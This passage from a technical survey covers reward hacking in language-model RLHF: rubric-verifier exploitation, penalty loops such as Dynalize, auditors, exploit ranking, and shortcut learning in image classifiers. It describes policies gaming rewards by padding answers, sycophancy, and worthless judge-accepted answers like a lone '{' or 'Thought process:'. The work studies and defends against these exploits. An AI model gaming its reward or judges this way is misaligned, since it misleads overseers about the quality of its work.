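Optimisation improves the answer at first because the initial answer is too thin, but further optimisation makes it much worse. If accuracy cannot fall below −4, quality ends at −16.06.

The argument requires attributes to trade off against each other, and surface features don't always do this. For example, a response can sound confident without having less room for accurate content. In the linear-Gaussian model, an attribute left out of the reward doesn't change if it is uncorrelated with everything in the reward, and the KL penalty stops optimisation well before any attribute reaches its minimum.

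Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that updating the reward in rounds can help in principle. If the optimiser wastes no resources, and the reward includes the attributes on which an extra unit of resources is currently worth most to people, small increases in reward make people better off. This holds until the policy has moved far enough that developers must choose the attributes again, so they have to know in each round which attributes matter most.

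### Effort that moves between tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. A bonus for a task the employer can measure may draw effort away from one the employer can't, so a weak bonus, or none, can be best.

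Suppose an employee gets satisfaction worth 1 per unit of effort from each of two tasks, and the cost of effort is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂. The last term means that more effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. Without a bonus, the employee puts 0.67 units into each. A bonus of 1 per unit for the first task raises effort on that task to 2 units and reduces effort on the second to zero.

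The linear-Gaussian model has the same mathematics. The KL penalty for shifting the feature means by a vector μ is β × ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which is quadratic, like the employee's cost. With two features, competing tasks correspond to a negative correlation, −0.5 in this example. Removing the reward for length, like ending a bonus, lets features that competed with length recover.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to incomplete contracts and argues that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering.

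### Nineteen objectives and a verbosity correction

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that gives a response 19 scores for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network weights each objective based on the prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

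Most of the objectives turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, so any such weighting would favour long answers. ArmoRM therefore replaces each score rᵢ with

rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score

where λᵢ makes the rank correlation between the adjusted score and the verbosity score zero on the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 89.3 for one with 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM also differs from the ordinary model in its training data and its gating, so the comparison does not isolate the verbosity correction, and RewardBench does not test what an optimised policy writes.

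The final reward may still correlate with verbosity even if every adjusted score is uncorrelated with it, because the gating weights vary with the prompt. Suppose the adjusted correctness score rises with verbosity on mathematics prompts and falls by as much on chat prompts. Its overall correlation with verbosity is zero, but if the gating network uses correctness only for mathematics prompts, the reward favours verbose solutions to them.

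The correction also covers only verbosity, and ArmoRM still strongly favoured bold text in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs.

A correlation measured on ordinary responses also may not hold for unusual ones. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that even if a proxy correlates well with the true reward under the reference policy, the true reward can be arbitrarily low for behaviour that this policy never produces.

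### Caps on each component

Constrained optimisation keeps several reward components but caps each one to try to prevent harm from over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set each cap at the value beyond which the component is no longer a useful proxy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and describes how to find a cap. Developers train policies with PPO and no KL penalty, plot the policies' scores on a separate evaluation measure, and look for the reward at which that measure peaks.

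Training then keeps the policy close to the reference policy while bringing each component to its cap. A component's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the component is below its cap and falls while it is above. The multipliers range from −1 to 1, so a component that overshoots can start to count against a response. Other constrained methods, such as the one in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), set minimum thresholds, which do not stop a component from growing too far.

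Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between components significantly affects where overoptimisation begins. In an invented example, two components with equal variance both reward thoroughness, and readers are happiest when the components add up to 3. If their correlation is ρ, optimising the first alone raises the second by ρ for each unit, so quality peaks when the first reaches 3/(1 + ρ), which is 3 if the components are uncorrelated and 2 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, developers who find the caps separately will set each at 2, and a policy that reaches both will total 4, which is past the peak. They need to vary the components together to find the right caps. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose an adaptive method that searches for the caps during a single training run.

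At the optimum, a cap has the same effect as a smaller fixed weight on the component, so the covariance rule applies to caps as well as penalties. But once every component is at its cap, moving further no longer increases the reward, which prevents the general expansion that occurs at a fixed KL distance. The caps will be too high if the evaluation measure also overvalues length.

### Removing features one by one or together

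If developers know the weights of two features and subtract them from the reward, the order makes no difference. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential factor for each correction, and the factors combine:

exp(−a₁f₁/β) × exp(−a₂f₂/β) = exp(−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂)/β)

In the four-feature example with β = 1, removing the weights on length and formatting leaves mean confidence at 0.30 and mean formatting at zero, regardless of which weight is removed first. Confidence rises in the round that removes the weight on length.

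This equivalence fails if developers estimate each weight by regressing on one feature at a time, because each estimate then includes part of the effect of correlated features. The table shows such regressions for the same example, using the reference policy's responses.

| Procedure | Weight left on length | Weight left on formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the true weights, in any order | 0 | 0 |
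| Regress on length, correct, then regress on formatting | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| Regress on formatting, correct, then regress on length | 0.25 | −0.40 |

Correcting for formatting first leaves a reward that still favours length and now penalises formatting. Regressing on all the features at once would recover the true weights.

Order also matters when developers remove directions from a reward model's internal state, as Fein and colleagues do. Unless two directions are perpendicular, removing the second puts back some of the first. Developers can avoid this by removing everything in the plane that contains both.

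Another exception arises when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference policy. If the first round removed only length from the reward, the policy may have learned to use more formatting. Removing formatting from the reward in the second round doesn't train the policy to use less of it, and the KL penalty now helps preserve the extra formatting.

Corrections to the training data can also overlap. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a surface feature. Training on ties makes a model rely less on such features. The paper proves that the effects of different ties simply add up only while their total weight in training is small. Training on one tie leaves less for a similar tie to correct.

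### What policies exploit in a rubric

Rubric rewards take the many-attribute approach furthest. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. A language model called a verifier marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The medical rubrics in RubricHub, a widely used collection, average about 30 criteria.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The training reward came from either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three independent judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses against the same rubrics but never supplied the reward.

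Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three judges rejected. With the weak verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

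Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, confirmed that the weak verifier led to worse answers late in training. The policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the stronger verifier, it ended at 0.316.

The remaining exploitation under the stronger verifier is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts' labels about as well as each of the three judges did, so some of the credits that the judges rejected may have been correct.

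Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36.0% of cases the response met only part of the criterion, in 34.6% the verifier credited something the response left unstated, and in 29.4% the verifier accepted a loosely related point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Improving the verifier thus reduced all three kinds of exploitation without shifting the policy from one to another.

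### What the rubric leaves out

An accurate verifier cannot correct for what the rubric omits. On the medical questions, when the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger verifier to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
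| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This pattern resembles the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Criteria requiring something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, responses met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about errors or unwanted content, down from 51.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

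The instructions for the rating without a rubric may exaggerate the decline, because they tell the judges to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. The share of presence criteria met correlated with length (0.53) and with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the proportion of incorrect claims. Longer answers therefore contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. The covariance rule would predict longer answers if thorough responses tend to be long, but these correlations can't confirm the rule, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated across its stages.

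### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy can learn one template that satisfies the same generic criteria on every prompt, changing the criteria might make the template less useful. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every GRPO step. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards were comparable.

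GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded the policy on questions from other benchmarks. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B. All rows except the first are averages over steps 400 to 600. Overclaimed criteria are those that GPT-4o-mini credited and the gold judge rejected.

| | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
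|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gold score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average gold score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Overclaimed criteria | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Training reward | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout slowed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. On science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without. Averaged over the random choices, dropout changes only the scale of the advantages that guide training, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The covariance rule therefore predicts roughly the same optimum with or without dropout. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from noise, which makes a shortcut that satisfies a single criterion slower to learn.

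Correlated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the average gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain is doubtful because it came from the only combination with two runs of each method, and in the other pair of runs, dropping criteria independently scored 1.1 points higher.

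They also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group disagree. In a single run, it did worse than ordinary training, with an average gold score of 27.0 on medical questions. A possible reason is that optimisation can most easily change scores on high-variance criteria, including through shortcuts.

The evidence on off-target features is encouraging, but it does not cover confidence or sycophancy. Without dropout, responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. Responses stayed more varied with dropout, and the gains were largest on criteria that require substance. On the medical benchmark, for example, 50% dropout raised the pass rate for taking the user's context into account from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the rate for communication hardly changed.

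*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training begins, and could be combined with dropout.

### Causal reward models

All of these methods require someone to list the attributes. A causal reward model is meant to separate the causes of human preference from features that merely correlate with it, without such a list. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called CausalRM. It splits the network's internal state into two parts and calculates the reward from the first alone. A second predictor is trained to predict the preferred response from the other part, while the split is adjusted to make that predictor fail. Another training term encourages the two parts together to retain the original information.

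However, this objective does not identify causes. It pushes whatever predicts the annotators' choices, which can include length, into the part that determines the reward. It also limits how much information that part retains, which may help filter out weak correlates.

CausalRM nonetheless did well in tests of two surface features. On mathematics solutions, its average score hardly changed with length, while other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. This test pooled answers to different problems, so it could miss a length preference among answers to the same problem.

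For the other test, Yang, Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested on data where the opening appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses. CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than when trained on clean data, while an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate. They describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the opening is closer to a stock phrase than to agreement with a user's mistake.

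Policies trained with CausalRM also performed better. After PPO with CausalRM, the mathematics policy answered 74.0% of test problems correctly, compared with 67.8% after PPO with an ordinary reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. Training with InfoRM, an earlier method that also filters the internal state without a list of features, reduced accuracy to 48.0%. InfoRM itself was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model at picking the better solution.

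The tests of length and the stock opening scored existing responses, whereas the main policy results are answer accuracy and win rates. These policy results show that the true reward can rise under CausalRM, at least in mathematics, but they do not show whether the policy's responses also changed in length, tone or agreement with users.

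## Penalties written during training

In Dynalize, the method of Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model writes a list of features while the policy trains, whereas causal reward models do without such a list. Dynalize leaves a dated log of penalties, and one exploit seems to follow another in it.

### How the loop works

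Every five training steps, a language model called the proposer reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, grouped by prompt, along with their reward model scores. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring responses have and the lower-scoring ones lack, and proposes at most one penalty. The penalty's description must be specific enough to check on a single response. A language model with a different prompt then compares the proposal with the existing penalties and rejects it if it overlaps with any of them.

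A judge, also a language model, checks every response against all the active penalties. Each match counts against the response with a weight of 0.5. The loop retires penalties that responses no longer trigger and can reintroduce them later. The reward model doesn't change, so at the optimum the covariance rule applies to each penalty as it does to a length penalty.

*DR Tulu* (2025) had already applied a similar idea to rubric rewards. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it adds negative rules to its rubrics as new forms of reward hacking appear.

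### Results in counselling and creative writing

For counselling, Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on anonymised real conversations, one reply at a time. They evaluated it on MindEval, where the policy counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each. A judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For creative writing, they trained a policy on story prompts and evaluated it on EQ-Bench, which scores 96 stories on a scale from 0 to 100.

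| | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, peak | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The penalties raised both peaks and removed about three quarters of the later decline in counselling and just over half in creative writing. Since quality improved, the penalties as a whole did not cause bias substitution, even if some other feature shifted.

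The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations. All three judges scored the policy with penalties higher at the end of training, by 0.45 to 0.64 points. Its lead was largest on the criterion that marks down formulaic and repetitive replies, which is close to what the penalties target, but it also led on the other four. The counselling comparison used only one run of each kind.

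In sample replies to a client who said that irritation "kinda took over", the policy trained without penalties wrote about 200 words. It opened with "Okay", recounted the client's week and offered three exercises to choose from. The policy trained with penalties wrote about 30 words, asking what the client did, said or felt as the irritation built up. This reply still opened with "Got it" and asked two questions in a row, both habits that the penalties had targeted.

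### The 20 counselling penalties

The loop accepted 20 penalties in 200 steps.

| Step | Penalised behaviour |
|---|---|
| 5 | Telling clients what they have realised before they say so |
| 15 | Wrapping a question in hypotheticals or metaphors |
| 25 | Explaining the science behind a simple activity |
| 30 | Restating the client's words at length before a question |
| 37 | Asking two or more questions at once |
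| 47 | Opening with filler such as "Okay, so" |
| 57 | Explaining the clinical purpose of a suggested exercise |
| 62 | Commenting on the conversation itself |
| 72 | Turning to future plans when the client is discussing the present |
| 87 | Putting a disclaimer before an observation |
| 97 | Offering a menu of options |
| 102 | Giving a short lecture on why a symptom matters |
| 112 | Hedging a question |
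| 117 | Paraphrasing the client in denser, more clinical language |
| 152 | Inserting asides between dashes |
| 162 | Explaining how a technique works |
| 167 | Promising that an exercise won't be a burden |
| 177 | Explaining a technique at length before proposing it |
| 182 | Repeating that the client needn't do the exercise perfectly |
| 187 | Giving very detailed instructions for a simple task |

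Some of these penalties overlap despite the filter. Those from steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 all concern explanations the client did not ask for, and there are two each for restatement, hedging and reassurance. Counting each group once leaves about 13 distinct behaviours. The repeated penalties on unrequested explanations suggest that the policy kept some of this habit rather than replacing it with a new one.

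In creative writing, the loop accepted 15 penalties for flaws such as villains who suddenly change their minds and stakes that grow to cosmic scale. Without penalties, the share of stories containing the word "galactic" rose from 1% to 59%. The loop penalised excessive length at step 25, later removed that penalty, and restored it at step 45, apparently because the stories had become too long again.

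### Exploits side by side

The run without penalties is strong evidence against reading the counselling log as a series of penalties that each drove the policy to a new trick. In that run, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, although no penalty had pushed the policy away from anything else. More than 90% of that policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns, and the average reply showed more than four. Overlapping descriptions inflate the average, since one unrequested explanation can match several of them. Still, the policy had clearly learned many of these habits at the same time.

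The loop would add penalties one after another even if every behaviour had been present from the start. It adds at most one new penalty every five steps and allows no repeats, so listing 20 behaviours takes about 100 steps. Common behaviours also tend to be listed first, because a behaviour found in 5% of responses is missing from about one in five samples of 32 responses. The proposer's instructions include stacked questions, formulaic openings and excessive length as typical examples of reward hacking, which may have influenced what it found.

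Evidence of substitution would be a behaviour that became more common with penalties than without them. Baldo and colleagues compared the two policies on new conversations and found that the penalties suppressed the listed patterns. However, a replacement that the proposer never noticed would not be on the list. They also recorded each behaviour during training only from the point when its penalty began, so the record cannot show, for example, whether disclaimers increased after the penalty on filler. Applying all 20 descriptions to responses from every stage of both runs would answer this.

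Restating, hedging and lecturing all make replies longer, so they may well occur together. If they do, the covariance rule gives a reason to expect that a penalty on one will make the others rarer too, rather than more common, as substitution would.

The patterns also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model does not score, presumably because the same parameters produce both.

### Retraining the reward model

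An attempt to repair the reward model provides better evidence that exploitation can move. Baldo and colleagues paired responses to the same prompt from the training run, marking one that triggered no penalties as preferred over one that triggered at least one. The preferred response also had to score above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.

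The new model was 78.61% accurate on the test set, compared with 78.48% for the original. The policy exploited it in the same way during training, with MindEval scores rising and then falling while the reward kept rising. With the new reward model, Dynalize wrote 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from those found before.

The published descriptions suggest more continuity than that. Eight of the 15 closely match penalties in the first list:

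- unrequested explanations of the clinical rationale
- restating the client's words (two penalties)
- asking several questions at once (two penalties)
- questions with built-in answer options
- interpretations that go beyond what the client said
- over-detailed action plans

One title, "Stacked multi-part questions", appears in both lists. Two more penalties, for padding with hypothetical scenarios and for offering an interpretation before a question, partly match. The remaining five are new and cover extremely short replies, generic sign-offs, praise for the client's "useful" observations, questions about an exercise the client has not yet done, and abstract questions about inner experience.

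A third list, from a separate experiment with the original reward model, provides a rough control. In that experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated client. Baldo and colleagues thought the reward model might penalise repetitive openings once it could see them in the conversation history, but the policy hacked the reward again. About six of the list's 13 penalties closely match the first list. These counts depend on how strictly one compares the descriptions, but two lists from the same reward model seem to differ about as much as the lists from before and after retraining.

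The change in the list is therefore weak evidence that retraining moved exploitation to new behaviours. Retraining may have left many of the old preferences in place. Baldo and colleagues compared the overall accuracy of the two reward models, but not how strongly each favoured the listed behaviours. Their selection rule may also have preserved other biases, because every preferred response in the new pairs had to score well on the original reward model.

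The penalties on very short replies and generic sign-offs are the most likely to reflect a real shift. Most of the first list concerns unnecessary words, so the preferred responses in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on those pairs could have learned to favour brevity itself. But the experiment did not measure this, and the penalties active in the second run could also have shortened replies.

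One round of retraining may also be too few. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained reward models over four rounds, each time collecting preferences on responses from the latest policy. A gold reward model replaced human annotators. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the data from all earlier rounds helped most. The gains diminished after three rounds for most versions of the method, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original policy was most robust, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

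In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) had more success by deliberately searching for flaws in the reward model. They trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. In each round, they added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response beat one of these adversarial responses, then retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train without showing reward hacking for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models.

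These flaws were cruder than the counselling habits. For example, leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The search relies on disagreement between two reward models, so its eventual failure doesn't rule out errors that both models share.

### An auditor trained in advance

Beigi and colleagues also use an adversary to find exploits, but they leave the reward model unchanged. In their method, adversarial reward auditing, a policy called the Hacker learns to earn high reward. A small network called the Auditor takes the reward model's internal state as input and learns to distinguish the Hacker's responses from responses that people preferred. The Hacker earns extra reward for fooling the Auditor, so each has to adapt as the other improves.

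The Auditor then stops learning, and an ordinary policy trains on the adjusted reward

reward × (probability of being genuine)^γ

where the Auditor supplies the probability and γ sets how severely the method treats suspected exploits. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.82 and exploits 0.19. At those values and with γ at 2, a genuine response keeps 67% of its reward and an exploit keeps 4%.

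With the Auditor, the policy gave in to users 38% of the time in the sycophancy test, compared with about 72% under plain PPO, and helpfulness did not decline. In the summarisation test, the average response was 162 tokens long, less than half the length under plain PPO.

An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also reduced others. Training it only on length bias lowered sycophancy to 42%, and training it only on sycophancy shortened summaries to 178 tokens. Training it on either of these exploits reduced cheating on programming tests less, from 61% to about 50%.

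The Hacker's exploits spread similarly. Training it only to cheat on programming tests raised its sycophancy from 36% to 59%. If exploits tend to grow together, suppressing one should help suppress the rest, the opposite of substitution. The covariance rule can't confirm this explanation because it does not apply to prompts outside training. Beigi and colleagues also did not track other surface features, such as stated confidence.

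The Auditor can discourage an exploit from the first training step, whereas Dynalize can penalise a behaviour only after it appears in responses. But the Auditor is fixed, so it can detect only exploits that resemble the Hacker's, while Dynalize continues to search for new ones. The Auditor also outputs only a probability, so it leaves no readable list of what it suppressed.

### Ranking exploits before training

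Dynalize's log does not test either prediction. Baldo and colleagues did not measure each behaviour's correlation with reward before it appeared, so the order of the penalties cannot be compared with a ranking of correlations. The proposer chose behaviours found in higher-scoring responses, which suggests only that their correlations with reward were positive. The log also contains no covariances between behaviours.

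Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ranked exploits in advance in a simpler setting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with GRPO. The only reward came from a language model judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote these on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added 14 such patterns to its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then multiplied how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result the pattern's exposure.

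The policy adopted at least one exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of these 12 runs, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of them was it also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in only two was it the pattern the policy produced most often. All 12 runs used hard problems, where few ordinary answers earned a reward, so a successful exploit had a larger advantage.

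The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it came from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. Baldo and colleagues' work on two reward models with nearly equal test accuracies supports the same conclusion.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two of these, they blocked the exploit that had taken hold first in the original run. Another exploit took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. This is clear evidence that a policy can turn to another exploit when developers block one. The replacement ranked second by exposure in one run and third in the other. In the latter run, the judge accepted the predicted replacement 30% of the time, compared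 with 26% for all the policy's initial responses, so the pattern gave almost no advantage.

A second score used by Lyu and colleagues allows for this by subtracting the average acceptance rate:

how often the policy produces the pattern × (the pattern's acceptance rate − the average acceptance rate)

This is exactly the covariance between the pattern and the reward under the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues also divide it by the standard deviation of the reward, which does not change how patterns rank within a run. The score identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs with exploitation. Both the score and exposure identified it in six later runs with only two added patterns. Correlation with reward, calculated from the published rates for those six runs, ranks the two patterns in the same order. These runs therefore support ranking exploits by how they relate to reward, but cannot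 show whether covariance or correlation is the better measure.

Unlike the counselling habits, these exploits are mutually exclusive. An answer that consists of "{" cannot also consist of "Thought process:", but a counselling reply can restate, hedge and lecture all at once. If two mutually exclusive patterns have frequencies p and q, their covariance is −pq. Penalising one should therefore make the other more common, and the effect is larger when the penalised pattern is already common.

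One exploit can also replace another when no fix has been applied. In one run, "{" took hold at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by the end of training "Thought process:" had replaced "{". The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, but the policy had rarely written it at the start. Once most responses contain a successful exploit, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often has an advantage. A new exploit that appears after a fix may therefore have appeared anyway, and only a comparison run without the fix can show whether the fix caused it.

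A policy may also fail to exploit a flaw in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with biases planted in a rubric judge. Two of the settings produced no reward hacking, possibly because the policy rarely showed the behaviour the bias favoured to begin with.

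## Shortcuts in image and text classifiers

Blocking the exploit a policy uses most can lead it to use another, but experimenters rarely know everything that a policy could exploit. Classifiers, which learn to label a fixed set of examples, allow more controlled tests. Experimenters can plant several misleading features in the training data, choose how well each predicts the label, and remove them one at a time.

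A feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Many of the training pictures of cardboard cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, happen to carry a watermark in Chinese characters. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, relies on the watermark as a shortcut for recognising cartons. When they laid a similar watermark over every test image, the classifier's accuracy across all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

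### Two planted shortcuts

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with 8,000 training images, to study two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object beside it. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both fail to match in only 0.25% of the training images, or about 20.

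After ordinary training, ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on test images weighted to match the training mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels for a known shortcut, mostly to reweight or resample the training data. The table shows how many points accuracy falls when one shortcut is misleading, with negative numbers for gains. The baselines differ slightly because the labels also determined when training stopped.

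| | Background labels: background misleads | Background labels: object misleads | Object labels: background misleads | Object labels: object misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| gDRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| DI | −2.2 | 27.0 | 36.1 | −2.8 |
| SUBG | −1.3 | 36.4 | 60.2 | −2.5 |
| DFR | 9.8 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 8.6 |

In all eight cases, the loss from the unlabelled shortcut grew, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. SUBG had the largest increases. It discards images until all groups are the same size, leaving about 800 of the 8,000 here, so some of the increase may come from having less data. With labels for both shortcuts, all four methods reduced both losses, but accuracy on the ordinary mix fell to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

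Methods that don't use shortcut labels gave more varied results. Nine of 12 runs increased one of the two losses, in some cases by only 3% or 4%, and the other three increased neither. One of the three used SD, a regularisation method, which reduced the loss caused by a misleading object from 11.2 points to 3.6 and left the loss caused by the background almost unchanged.

A classifier's reliance on a second shortcut can also grow when no fix is applied. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary classifier's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced test cases and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Methods that infer the shortcut from an early version of the classifier therefore suppressed either the background or the object, depending on how long that version had trained, and increased the loss from the other.

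The ImageNet results are weaker evidence. Varying the textures in the training images increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the difference is three images.

### Correcting for all known shortcuts at once

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which requires a list of the shortcuts and a way to alter each one in an image. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, on top of a shared network. Another layer estimates which alteration a new image most resembles, and the final layers' predictions are weighted accordingly.

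On UrbanCars, this reduced the losses to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, with 96.7% accuracy on the ordinary mix. On ImageNet, it reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Covering every known shortcut seems to matter more than the ensemble. A single final layer trained on all the altered ImageNet images also beat ordinary training on all five measures of shortcut reliance, though its gains were smaller than the full method's on most of them. Neither version addresses unknown shortcuts.

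### Why correcting for one shortcut can lower accuracy

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of when partial correction does harm. It concerns edits that change a shortcut but preserve the label, such as replacing the background behind a car. Training on random versions of a shortcut makes it useless for predicting the label, and Alavi calls such a shortcut "covered".

The theory assumes a linear classifier and shortcuts that are independent of each other once the label is fixed. Each feature has a salience, s = log[p/(1 − p)], where p is how often it agrees with the label in training. The core feature, such as the car itself, has a salience too. For any group of images in which the core feature is intact, the margin is

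core salience + saliences of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − saliences of uncovered shortcuts that mislead

The classifier is right when the margin is above zero. In this invented example, the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in training (salience 2.20), the background 95% (salience 2.94) and a watermark 80% (salience 1.39).

| Margin when: | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Background covered | Both covered |
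|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

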